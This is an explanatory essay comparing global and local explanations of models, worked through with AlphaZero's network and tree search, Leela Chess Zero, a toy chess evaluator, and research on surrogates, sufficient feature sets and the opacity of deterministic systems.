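# Explaining a Whole Model and Explaining a Single Decision, in Machines and Human Experts

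## How AlphaZero chooses a move

A global explanation describes how a person or program makes decisions in general, while a local explanation gives the reasons for one particular decision. A bank's customers might want a global explanation of its credit-scoring program and a local explanation in the letter that turns them down. Chess is useful for comparing the two because strong human players have published explanations of their moves for well over a century, while the strongest programs play better than any human but don't explain their moves. Much of the research begins with AlphaZero, a program that the London company DeepMind introduced in December 2017.

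AlphaZero is built around a model, a fixed function that turns an input into an output. The function contains numbers called weights, whose values were set during training. A toy model of house prices might multiply the floor area by one weight and add a second weight if there is a garden. The input is the floor area and whether there is a garden, the output is the price, and it is easy to see what each weight does. A neural network is also a model, but it has millions of weights arranged in layers, and each layer's output goes into the next.

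### The network and its training

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position as input. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that first described the program, represents this input as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 squares by 8. The stack has fourteen grids for the current position and fourteen for each of the seven before it. Twelve of the fourteen show where each kind of piece stands, six for the player to move and six for the opponent, and the other two record repetitions of the position. The last seven grids in the stack hold the castling rights, the side to move, the move count and the number of moves without progress, which matters for the fifty-move draw. Nothing in the input describes king safety or pawn structure, or indicates that a queen is worth more than a knight.

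The network outputs a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move. (The network has 4,672 slots for moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest.) The value is a single number that estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* entry, the body of the network is one initial layer followed by 19 blocks of two layers each. Every layer computes 256 numbers per square from the previous layer's numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. The blocks alone therefore contain more than 22 million weights, none of which is labelled.

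Older engines were easier to interpret in this respect. When Stockfish won the computer championship in 2016, it scored a quiet position by adding up weighted features that its programmers had chosen, such as material, mobility, trapped pieces and king safety. Choosing a move was still complicated because it also involved a large search, but a chess player would recognise the terms that made up the score of any one position.

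AlphaZero's weights started as random numbers, and DeepMind gave the program the rules of chess and no human games to copy. It played against itself. For every position in a finished game, the training procedure kept the result z and a set of search probabilities π, which record how the search had divided its effort among the legal moves. It then adjusted the weights so as to shrink this quantity:

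(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

The first term is large when the value v was far from the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves a, is large when the policy p gave a low probability to the moves the search explored most. Training therefore shifts the policy towards those moves, without anyone supplying a reason why a move was good. The improved policy then makes the next search better.

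AlphaZero's chess training took about nine hours and 44 million games, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. It passed Stockfish after four hours. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in the journal *Science* in December 2018. They reported a 1,000-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The same algorithm, trained separately for each game, also beat the best programs at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a player can be both general and strong.

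### One move, step by step

The network can play chess without search by taking the move with the highest policy probability, but it is much weaker that way. The best measurement comes from AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose search AlphaZero took over almost unchanged. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 for the network with search. A 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four, and the gap here is 2,130 points. Explaining how AlphaZero plays therefore requires explaining the search as well as the network.

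The search builds a tree. Its root is the position on the board, its branches are legal moves, and each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. The program repeats a loop of three steps, 800 times per move during training and far more often in a match:

1. Select. Start at the root and follow the move with the highest score under the rule given below. Do the same at the next position, and the next, until the path reaches a position that is new to the tree.
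2. Evaluate. Run the network once on the new position. Its policy supplies the starting probabilities for the moves available there, and its value is the estimate of how the game will end. If the game is already over, the rules supply the result.
3. Back up. Carry that value back along the path to the root. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average result takes in the new value, with the sign reversed at alternate levels because what is good for White is bad for Black.

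When the time is up, AlphaZero plays the move at the root with the most visits.

The selection rule in step 1 gives each move the score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P its policy probability, n the number of visits it has had, and N the number of visits that all the moves from that position have had together. The constant c sets the balance between the two halves. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The second half is a bonus for moves that the policy rated highly and the search has so far neglected, and it shrinks as n grows.

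Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 99 visits, so √N is about 9.95. Of the 32 legal moves, move A has had 60 visits, move B has had 39, and the other 30 have had none. Each of those 30 has a policy probability of 0.01, and its Q stays at zero, the value of a draw, until its first visit.

| Move | P | Q | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.147 | 0.647 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.62 | 39 | 0.037 | 0.657 |
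| Any other | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The search visits B next, even though the network's policy gave A six times the prior probability of B. The evaluations from further down the tree narrowly outweigh the policy.

AlphaZero searches B next, but if the search stopped now it would play A, which has 60 visits to B's 39, even though B has the better average. Suppose the search continues and, for simplicity, both averages stay fixed, though in a real search they would drift as new positions came in. B gets the next eight visits before A gets another. The two moves are level at around 150 total visits, and by 800 B has about 600 and A about 200, so AlphaZero plays B. It chooses by visits instead of averages because a high average over a handful of visits can be a fluke, while a move only collects hundreds of visits if its average holds up as the search continues.

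Something like this happened in the first published game against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues printed snapshots of the search before White's 30th move, taken at intervals from 100 to a million simulations, each showing the ten most visited positions. AlphaZero considered pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually pushed a different pawn to d5.

Training usually requires variety, so the program picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts and adds noise to the policy at the root. In matches it plays the move with the most visits, except for a little randomness in the opening against one version of Stockfish that used a fixed opening book. AlphaGo Zero's search keeps the part of the tree below the move just played and continues from there, so the visit counts behind a move can include visits from earlier turns.

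AlphaZero's search trees get large. In the 2018 match, it spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, or nine minutes for the first move of a three-hour game. At the 60,000 positions a second that Silver and colleagues measured, that comes to about 32 million positions. Stockfish searched 60 million positions a second. It worked out the best play for both sides and used the score at the end of that line, so one badly misjudged position could determine its choice of move. AlphaZero instead averaged its evaluations of the positions it searched below a move, and Silver and colleagues argued in the preprint that the network's errors then tend to cancel out.

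### The vocabulary of chess engines

In research on chess programs, a ply is one move by one side. Chess players count White's move and Black's reply together as one move, so a search ten plies deep looks five moves ahead for each player.

Chess engines traditionally score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +150 means that the engine rates the position as equivalent to being a pawn and a half ahead. In the 2017 match, Stockfish resigned once its score had stayed at −900, roughly the value of a queen, for ten moves in a row. AlphaZero did not use centipawns and resigned when its chance of winning fell to 5%. Its value output is an expected result, so a centipawn score for this kind of network has to be calculated with a conversion formula.

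The principal variation is the sequence of best moves an engine has found so far for each side in turn. In a search tree like AlphaZero's, it is the path from the root that follows the most visited move at each position. Commentators have it on screen when they report what "the computer" would do, and it is the closest thing to a reason that most engines display.

### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind published its papers, pseudocode for the algorithm and a few hundred of AlphaZero's games, but never released the program or the weights. So outside researchers can study the games, but they cannot give AlphaZero a new position or see what happens inside the network.

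Much of the later research therefore uses Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0, an open-source engine that programmers built from DeepMind's published descriptions. Like AlphaZero's, its networks learn from self-play games, which volunteers run on their own computers. Anyone can download the weights. Lc0 searches with the same selection rule as AlphaZero, then plays the most visited move.

Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* lists the differences between Lc0 and AlphaZero. Lc0's network now outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss instead of a single value. The search converts these into one number, in the simplest version by subtracting the probability of losing from the probability of winning. Another output estimates how many moves are left in the game. Lc0 gives an unvisited move an initial value somewhat below the average for the position it is played from, whereas AlphaZero starts it at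 zero. The largest change is that Lc0's network is now a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which lets each square use information from every other square directly, not only from its neighbours.

A finding about Leela's internals is good evidence of what this kind of training can produce, but weaker evidence about AlphaZero. DeepMind's separate training runs all reached similar strength, but two equally strong networks may choose their moves differently.

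### Two questions for a machine and a champion

People who have studied AlphaZero's games can give a fair account of how it plays. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind article written to accompany the 2018 paper, quotes the grandmaster Matthew Sadler on the way the program's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king" and describes how it will give up material early for gains that come much later. Garry Kasparov, world champion from 1985 to 2000, found the program's style dynamic and much like his own.

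Sadler's description does not explain why AlphaZero pushed the pawn to d5 on move 30 instead of the one to c6, since either move might suit an attacking player. The move to d5 had the most visits, but that is little help to someone who wants to know what was wrong with c6.

The same two questions apply to a human champion. Gukesh Dommaraju of India won the title in 2024 (ChessBase, *The young king faces his toughest challenge*, 2026) and was defending it in Geneva as of 9 December 2026. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 12* (2026) reports that the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan, led by two points and needed half a point from the last two games. Gukesh had the white pieces in the twelfth game, chose a dubious plan and lost in 33 moves.

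A trainer who had worked through a few hundred of Gukesh's games could say a good deal about how he plays. A reporter can ask Gukesh, but not AlphaZero, why he chose a particular plan in a particular position, though Gukesh may not know the reason himself.

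## Explaining the whole model and explaining one output

Matthew Sadler's remark that AlphaZero's pieces swarm around the enemy king is an informal global explanation. Whether such an account could explain a single move depends on the exact definitions of the two kinds of explanation. These are easiest to follow with a model small enough to write out in full.

Take a toy chess evaluator with two inputs. One is White's material balance M, a whole number of pawns from −9 to +9 that is never zero. The other is whether White's king is safe or exposed. The output is a score for White:

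score = M if the king is safe

score = −10 if the king is exposed

Suppose someone runs this evaluator on 1,000 positions. White's king is exposed in 20 of them, and in 10 of those 20 White is also behind in material. An observer might conclude that "it follows material", meaning that the score is positive when White is ahead and negative when White is behind. That rule gets the sign right in 990 positions, which are the 980 with a safe king and the 10 where White has both an exposed king and less material.

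If White is three pawns ahead (M = +3) but has an exposed king, the score is −10. "It follows material" would lead a reader to expect a positive score, but material had no effect here. With White's king exposed, the evaluator would have returned −10 for any value of M.

The rule also fails, less visibly, in the 10 positions where White is behind and the king is exposed. It predicts the correct sign there, but the exposed king produced the score. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output, so "It follows material" predicts 990 signs correctly but is faithful in 980 cases.

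### Approximating a model everywhere or nearby

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of explanation with one formula. The networks in the study predicted which of two recipes a person would prefer, but the definitions fit any model.

They start with a model f and a set of inputs A. A candidate explanation is another model T that takes the same inputs. Its error, L(T, f, A), measures how badly T's outputs match f's outputs over A. Its complexity, Ω(T), might be the number of rules in T or the depth of a decision tree. T explains f on A if

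L(T, f, A) ≤ (the lowest error of any candidate on A) + ε, and Ω(T) ≤ κ

where ε is a small tolerance and κ is a limit on complexity. Because the first condition compares T only with other candidates, a poor imitation can pass when all the candidates are poor, so a reader should also ask how large the error is.

The two kinds of explanation differ only in A. For a global explanation, A contains every input that matters for the task. For a local explanation of the output at one input x*, A is the neighbourhood

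B(x*, r) = all inputs x with d(x, x*) ≤ r

where d is a measure of distance and r is a chosen radius.

A simple model used as T is called a surrogate. "It follows material" is a global surrogate for the sign of the toy evaluator's score. Psychologists fit surrogates to human judges in much the same way. A surrogate only has to give outputs similar to the model's, so it can satisfy the definition and still be unfaithful to how the model works internally.

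Fossemò and colleagues credit the idea to LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains single predictions of any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The feature weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME works on any classifier because it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

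A model that is complicated overall may well be simple near one input. *Scope of Interpretability*, part of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, gives the example of apartment prices. Price may not rise in a straight line with size across the whole market, but for a particular apartment of 100 square metres, adding or removing 10 square metres may change the price at a nearly constant rate.

### What counts as near

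Someone has to choose the distance and the radius, and the explanation can change with the choice. In the toy evaluator, if a difference of one pawn counts as a distance of 1, a change in the king's safety counts as 10, and r is 2, then the neighbourhood of the M = +3 position with an exposed king contains five inputs. All five have an exposed king, with M from +1 to +5, and the surrogate "the score is −10" is exact on all of them.

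If a change in the king's safety counts as only 1, the neighbourhood also includes three inputs with a safe king, where M is +2, +3 and +4. The same surrogate is now wrong on three of the eight inputs, and a good surrogate has to include the king's safety.

The surrogate for the smaller neighbourhood is more accurate but explains the score less well. Although the king is the whole reason for the score, "the score is −10" leaves it out because the king's safety is the same in all five inputs. For tabular data, LIME's code by default sets the neighbourhood's width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, regardless of how the model behaves.

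Distance between inputs is an especially doubtful measure of similarity in chess. If White's king is on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a black rook about to reach White's back row will give checkmate. If the h-pawn is on h3 instead, the king can escape to h2, and White may be fine. These two positions differ in only two of the 7,616 numbers in AlphaZero's input, leaving aside the record of earlier positions. Yet positions that differ in the placement of half a dozen pieces can call for the same plan.

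A neighbourhood that is small by this count may therefore contain positions that have little in common, and there may be no simple surrogate that fits them all. One could instead treat positions as near when the network evaluates them similarly, but that assumes part of what we want to learn from the explanation.

### Why neither explanation supplies the other

The argument that a global explanation does not supply a local one has four premises:

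1. A global explanation is simpler than the model.
2. On some inputs, a simpler account gives the wrong output, or gives the right output for a reason that was not the model's.
3. To explain the output at x is to name what produced the output at x.
4. The global explanation does not indicate whether x is one of the inputs where it fails.

So a person who has only the global explanation cannot tell whether it explains the output at x. Someone who knows that the toy evaluator "follows material" has no reason to look at White's king, and will give the same explanation for the score of −10 as for any other score.

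Explaining one output doesn't explain the whole model either. A local explanation is accurate only in a region around x, and two models can agree throughout that region but differ everywhere else. For example, "The king was exposed, and that makes the score −10 whatever the material" fully explains one of the toy evaluator's scores. But it would work equally well for an evaluator that counts only knights when the king is safe, so we can't infer from it how the toy evaluator scores the other 980 positions.

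Premise 2 has some mathematical support. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. An explanation that matched the model on every input would be the same function, so it would have the same complexity. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on at least one input.

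The proof is sound, but the length of the shortest program is an odd measure of what people can understand. AlphaZero's weights came from a training procedure that DeepMind described in a few pages of pseudocode. If training had run in a fixed order, with every random choice drawn from a recorded seed, the procedure and seed would determine all 22 million weights and so count as a short description of the network. But reading the procedure and seed would not tell anyone why AlphaZero pushed a pawn to d5. For explanations that people can read, premise 2 depends more on how surrogates perform in practice than on the theorem.

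### The complete program as an explanation

Premise 1 invites the objection that a complete global explanation seems to supply every local one. A complete explanation would include the full program and its weights, and anyone who had these and the input could calculate the output, because it follows logically from them.

This is true of the toy evaluator, because anyone who has the two lines and the position can see which line applied. It is also true of a small decision tree, a model that reaches an answer through a series of questions. The reference page *Global vs Local Explanations* has one that recommends whether to play tennis, based on the outlook and, if the day is sunny, the humidity. The whole tree explains the classifier, and a single path through it (sunny, normal humidity, play) explains one recommendation.

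But calculating an output is not always the same as explaining it. Here is the toy evaluator again on one line, with s equal to 1 for a safe king and 0 for an exposed one:

score = s × M − 10 × (1 − s)

For M = +3 and an exposed king, this gives 0 × 3 − 10 × 1 = −10. Material now appears in the calculation, although it made no difference to the result. The reader can discover this only by asking whether another value of M would have changed the answer.

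It is easy to see which parts of the input mattered when the calculation is one line of arithmetic. A single evaluation by AlphaZero's network takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, because the network applies each of the 22 million weights in its blocks at all 64 squares. The calculation determines the output, but a person who had all of it would still need to find out which parts of the position mattered and which cancelled out.

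The objection therefore succeeds for programs that a person can follow. A program too long to follow exceeds any sensible limit κ, so it isn't an explanation under the definition above, even though it settles every output. (This is also one way in which a system with no randomness in it can remain opaque to an observer.)

### Linear models

Explaining the model differs from explaining one output even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A linear model looks like a better counterexample because the same weights seem to explain both, but each output also depends on the feature values. The earlier toy model of house prices has weights of 2,000 per square metre and 15,000 for a garden. The garden weight is the same for every house, but the garden's contribution to a price is that weight times the feature's value, which is 15,000 for a house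 with a garden and zero for a house without one. A feature can therefore matter a good deal to the model without adding anything to a particular price.

An input's contribution also depends on the baseline it is measured against. A missing garden lowers the price compared with the average house. Shapley values, one method for dividing any model's output among its inputs, use this kind of comparison.

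A linear model's weights and contributions are different, but multiplying a feature's weight by its value gives its contribution. Someone who knows that the model is linear can also recover the weight by dividing the contribution by the feature's value, unless that value is zero. The argument that neither explanation supplies the other therefore does not apply to linear models.

A linear model gives each feature the same weight whatever the other features are. In the toy evaluator, the weight on material is 1 when the king is safe and 0 when it is exposed, so no single list of weights is correct for every position. This argument applies to models whose features interact, as they nearly always do in chess.

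Even a linear model's weights can be misread. *Scope of Interpretability* describes a house-price model that gives the number of rooms a negative weight. The model already includes floor area, and among flats of the same size, buyers may prefer fewer and larger rooms. Someone who read the weight on its own would conclude that large houses with many rooms are cheap.

### Which surrogate is easier to find

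If each explanation has to be found separately, it matters which is harder to get. For surrogates, Rao gives a short proof that the local one is never harder. Suppose the best global surrogate within some complexity limit is never off by more than e. It is then never off by more than e in any neighbourhood, so it can serve as a local explanation anywhere. The best surrogate for a single neighbourhood, under the same limit, does at least as well there.

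Suppose a surrogate for the toy evaluator must be a single number. The evaluator's scores run from −10 to +9, so the best number for all positions is −0.5, which is off by up to 9.5. For positions with a safe king and M between +1 and +5, the number 3 is never off by more than 2.

The gap can be very large for models with many input variables. Rao approximates functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance to within δ, by dividing the input space into cells and assigning each a constant value. The number of cells grows roughly as (L/δ)^d, where d is the number of input variables. If L/δ is 10, two variables require about 100 cells and twenty require about 10^20. A local surrogate needs only the cells near one input.

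Rao goes further and argues that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ. That is reasonable when the neighbourhood is small enough for one constant to cover it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof again uses many cells but leaves out the storage needed for each cell's value. Chess also fits the assumption badly, because two positions that differ only in the pawn on h3 are very close together but lead to different results.

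### Sufficient sets

Surrogates imitate outputs. Another approach is to list the features that settle an output. A set of features S is sufficient at an input x if fixing those features at the values they have in x keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take:

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every input z

S is sufficient for the whole model if it is sufficient at every x.

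In the position with M = +3 and an exposed king, the king's exposure is sufficient to determine the score, because the score is −10 for every M. Material is not sufficient, because the score would be +3 with a safe king. The evaluator as a whole depends on both features.

One output can have several sufficient sets, so proving that a feature was enough to guarantee an output does not show that the feature produced it. Suppose that White is four pawns behind with an exposed king, and we want to explain only why the score is negative. The king's exposure guarantees a negative score. So does the material deficit, since the score would be −4 if the king were safe. But the evaluator did not use M to produce this score, so only the explanation that cites the king is faithful.

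People generally prefer small sets because they are easier to take in. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compared how hard it is to find the smallest set for linear classifiers (which output yes if a weighted sum reaches a threshold), decision trees and neural networks, all with yes-or-no features.

| Model | Smallest sufficient set for one output | Smallest sufficient set for the whole model |
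|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

An algorithm runs in "polynomial time" if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists treat as feasible. In an NP problem, a "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and in a coNP problem, a "no" answer does. Computer scientists expect every method for solving NP-complete and coNP-complete problems to take far longer than polynomial time in the worst case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because they would still be NP problems even for a computer that could solve coNP problems instantly.

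Explaining one output is easier than explaining the whole model for linear classifiers, but harder for trees and networks. The result for trees and networks is surprising if one expects a single output to be simpler to explain.

### Why the order reverses

Bassan and colleagues trace the reversal to a difference in the number of candidates. A whole model has exactly one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. It consists of every feature that is decisive for at least one input, where changing that feature alone changes the output. If changing several features together changes an output, then changing them one at a time must change it at some step, and the feature changed at that step is decisive there. The set can therefore be found by checking each feature once and keeping those that are decisive for some input, without searching through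 combinations of features.

A single output can have a very large number of such sets. For example, suppose a model answers yes when at least 10 of 20 switches are on. If all 20 are on, any 10 of them are sufficient and no 9 are, so that output has 184,756 smallest sets. The model as a whole has only one, which contains all 20 switches.

For a decision tree, checking a candidate set is quick. To test a set for the whole tree, it is enough to check, for each pair of end points with different answers, whether two inputs that agree on the set could reach one each. The local problem is hard because there are many candidates. For a neural network, even checking one candidate is coNP-complete. The global problem requires one such check per feature, which verification software can attempt. The local problem also requires a search through combinations of features.

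Linear classifiers are the opposite case. For one input, the weights and values show exactly how far changing each feature could move the total towards the opposite answer. One can then hold features fixed, starting with those that could move the total most, until changing all the rest together could not change the answer.

The global question is whether a feature is ever decisive, which depends on whether some of the other weights add up to the right number. Suppose the weights are 14, 10, 6 and 1, and the threshold is 17. The feature with weight 1 is decisive only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 16, and 10 + 6 does. With a threshold of 19, they would have to add up to 18, which no selection does, so the feature is never decisive. With 100 features there are 2^99 selections of the other weights, and for weights with many digits nobody knows a method that is always fast.

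Rao proves that a local surrogate is never harder to find than a global one, because a global surrogate can be reused locally without getting worse. The proof doesn't carry over to finding the smallest sufficient set. A global sufficient set is sufficient at every input, but a smaller set may be enough for a particular input. In the toy evaluator, the global set has two features, but the exposed king alone determines the score of −10.

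The results in the table concern finding the smallest sufficient set in the worst case, so it can still be worth looking for a sufficient set that may not be the smallest. In a decision tree, the features on the path to an answer are always sufficient for that answer, and anyone can read them off. The global sufficient set may be easy to find but useless. In chess, for every square there is surely some position where that square's contents decide the game, so the global sufficient set for a good evaluator is likely to be the entire board.

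The order also depends on the question. Bassan and colleagues show that, for a neural network, checking whether a feature is in every sufficient set is easy for one output but coNP-complete across all outputs. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies a different global explanation, a condition that every input with a given answer must meet. For the toy evaluator, "the king is safe and White is ahead" holds for every position with a positive score. No such condition covers the negative scores, because White may be behind, or exposed, or both. For linear classifiers, checking conditions of this kind is easy, but finding the smallest global sufficient set is hard. Calling a type of model "globally interpretable" is therefore misleading without naming the kind of explanation.

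### Sets that are sufficient most of the time

A set of features that works for nearly every input may be much smaller than one that works for every input, so one can measure how often a set works instead of requiring that it always does. For one output, the measure is the probability that a random input with the same values on those features gets the same output. For the whole model, it is the average of that probability over all inputs.

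The table below does this for the sign of the toy evaluator's score, assuming that White is ahead in half of the 980 positions with a safe king. The single case is the position with M = +3, an exposed king and a negative score.

| Features held fixed | Chance of the same sign, this case | Average over all 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 50% |
| Whether White is ahead | 2% | 98% |
| Whether the king is exposed | 100% | 51% |
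| Both | 100% | 100% |

Material explains the evaluator's scores very well on average but explains this score very badly. Both can be true because the average covers hundreds of ordinary cases and only a few like this one.

The middle column also falls before it rises. With nothing fixed, 51% of positions have a negative score, but only 2% do once White is known to be ahead. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that adding a feature never lowers the global average, whatever the model.

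This affects how to search for a small set of features. A simple procedure starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the figure least, stopping when any further removal would take the figure below a target such as 95%. If adding features never lowers the figure, then once no single feature can be removed, no group of features can be removed either, so the final set cannot be reduced further. This is not guaranteed for a single output, where the procedure may stop even though removing several features together would still meet the target.

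Bassan and colleagues show that, given a fixed list of example inputs, this procedure takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks. The corresponding problem for one output is NP-hard for neural networks. The difference in difficulty is greater when the goal is to find the smallest possible set. If the features vary independently, a similar procedure that adds features finds a global set whose size is within a constant multiple of the smallest. For one output, no efficient method can guarantee a set within any bounded multiple of the smallest, unless P equals NP.

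A drawback of allowing exceptions is that the whole model can have exponentially many irreducible sets instead of just one, so two researchers might report different sets for the same model and both be right.

A fixed list of examples covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a set that works on the list may miss interactions elsewhere. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, remove the list. Their method needs only to run the model on inputs of its choosing, and it rests on an identity. Write the two possible outputs as +1 and −1, and for a set of features K let f_K(x) be the average output over inputs that agree with x on K. Then

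global average for K = ½ × (1 + the mean of f_K(x)²)

In the toy evaluator, with K as material, the average output is −1 when White is behind and 0.96 when White is ahead. The mean of the squares of these two averages is 0.9608, so the formula gives 0.9804, which the table rounds to 98%.

To find a K that makes this large, the method treats the model as a sum of terms, each involving some of the features. It estimates the large terms by running the model on pairs of inputs that share some of their values. It then discards features that have little influence on those terms and tries every set of up to k of the remaining features. With high probability, the result is within a chosen margin of the best set of that size. The running time is manageable with many features but grows steeply with k.

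Koriche and Bounia tested the method on small neural networks for nine datasets with 8 to 20 features. It found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method that adds one feature at a time. But when the greedy method missed the best set, its choice was only slightly worse, and it took a fraction of a second, while the new method took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features.

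The new method is clearly better when features matter only in combination. In one test, the output depended on whether an odd or even number of hidden features were on, so no feature was informative alone. The greedy method found the right set in 7 of 120 runs with two or more hidden features, while the new method found it every time.

One of the nine networks judged finished games of tic-tac-toe. The best three-feature explanation was whether X held the centre and the two left-hand corners. The network gives the same answer for two random boards that match on those squares about 67% of the time. If knowing three of the nine squares leaves that much uncertainty about the answer in tic-tac-toe, a handful of features is unlikely to explain much about a chess network.

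The method is also some way from being usable on one. With around 60 features, it took several hours, and the influence was spread so thinly that the discarding step removed every feature. It assumes that features vary independently, but filling each square of a chessboard independently would produce boards with three white kings, or none.

### Putting local explanations together

A single local explanation doesn't explain the rest of the model, but a large collection of them might. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing users a varied selection of predictions, each with its LIME explanation, to give them an impression of the whole classifier.

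Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, turn a collection of local surrogates into a single global surrogate. They generate around 500 local surrogates for a model and measure how well each one predicts the model's output on every item in the dataset, including items far from the one it was made for. They then select a few surrogates, one at a time. At each step, they add the surrogate that most improves the overall fit when each item is matched to the selected surrogate that predicts it best. This procedure achieves at least 63% of the greatest improvement possible with the same number of surrogates.

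On many of the twelve datasets, five surrogates predicted the model's outputs on new data about as well as all 500. Most local explanations were redundant, and several often fitted the same item equally well. For a model that distinguishes two kinds of particle jet in simulated collisions, four surrogates were enough, and their weights matched what physicists expect. For example, a wider jet counted as evidence that it came from a gluon.

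Merging therefore produces a compact global explanation, but it can leave out how to tell which local surrogate applies to a new input. In the toy evaluator, two local surrogates, "the score is M" and "the score is −10", together reproduce every score. Which one applies to a new position depends on whether the king is exposed, and neither surrogate includes that condition.

Seppäläinen and colleagues give each new input the surrogate that belongs to the most similar item in the training data. They acknowledge that this has limitations and recommend choosing a distance measure that suits the data. In chess, this again raises the problem of deciding which positions count as near. If distance is the number of changed squares, the position with the pawn on h3 could easily receive the explanation that fits the position with the pawn on h2.

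## How a deterministic system can be a black box

The toy evaluator and AlphaZero's network are both deterministic, meaning that the same input and starting state always give the same output. Anyone who reads the toy evaluator's two lines can see why it scores a position at −10, but reading AlphaZero's weights does not show anyone why the network gives a position a value of 0.6.

The network is only arithmetic and leaves nothing to chance, but it can still be a black box because simple steps can interact in such numbers that no person can follow the result. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif connects the expectation that computer models should be easier to follow than any others with the definition of an algorithm as a finite series of unambiguous steps.

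The puzzle comes from running together four properties:

- Deterministic: the input and the starting state settle the output.
- Predictable in practice: a particular observer, with the time and tools available, can say in advance what the output will be.
- Open to inspection: an observer can look at the parts and read the numbers inside.
- Understood: an observer knows how the system gets from input to output, well enough to say what made the difference.

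A computer card game is deterministic but hard to predict. It shuffles with a fixed formula that turns one long number into the next, and a player who doesn't know the current number can't work out the next hand. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) describes a similar toy machine. A computer could calculate its outputs, but an observer who can extract only limited information from the machine cannot predict them.

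Prediction doesn't require understanding either. Someone with a copy of Leela's network can predict the value it gives any position by running the copy, without knowing how the pieces move. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* gives the example of a political science model in which a strong economy returns the governing party to power. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists don't consider it a satisfactory theory until they know what produces it.

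Leela's weights are also open to inspection, but downloading them explains nothing. And a system can be understood but unpredictable, as in the lower left of this table:

| | Understood | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The toy evaluator | AlphaZero's network after training |
| Random | A program that opens with the king's pawn if a coin lands heads and the queen's pawn if it lands tails | AlphaZero during training, when it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits |

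One sentence gives a complete global explanation of the coin-flipping program. The local explanation of today's opening is that the coin landed heads. If the coin is truly random, nothing further explains why it didn't land tails, even to someone who understands the program completely.

AlphaZero plays with almost no randomness in matches, but its choice of moves is just as hard for an observer to explain as it was in training, when it played more randomly.

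### Opacity depends on the observer

The argument that a deterministic system can be a black box has three premises:

1. A system is deterministic if its input and starting state settle its output, whether or not anyone is watching.
2. A system is opaque to an observer who lacks the knowledge needed to understand how it reaches its outputs.
3. The input and starting state can settle an output without giving a particular observer that knowledge.

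So a system can be deterministic and still be opaque to someone. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because two properties can be of different types and still exclude each other. The card game supports this premise because the formula determines every shuffle, yet the player doesn't know the formula.

Premise 2 comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Which elements are relevant can vary from person to person. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as essential to the justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone who could never know all the relevant elements because of the kind of being they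 are. A process might therefore be essentially opaque to humans but not to some other kind of mind.

This definition is strict, since ignorance of one relevant element is enough. It also seems to make most everyday technology opaque. Schliesser (2026) applies the idea to large language models in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* and argues that neither their users nor their engineers can follow the steps to an output as the model produces it. One reader asked whether refrigerators and televisions are opaque too, since he didn't know how they work. Schliesser answered that it depends on who is responsible for the system. A refrigerator is opaque to most owners, but a repairer can find out why it stopped cooling, whereas nobody can yet diagnose AlphaZero's network in that way.

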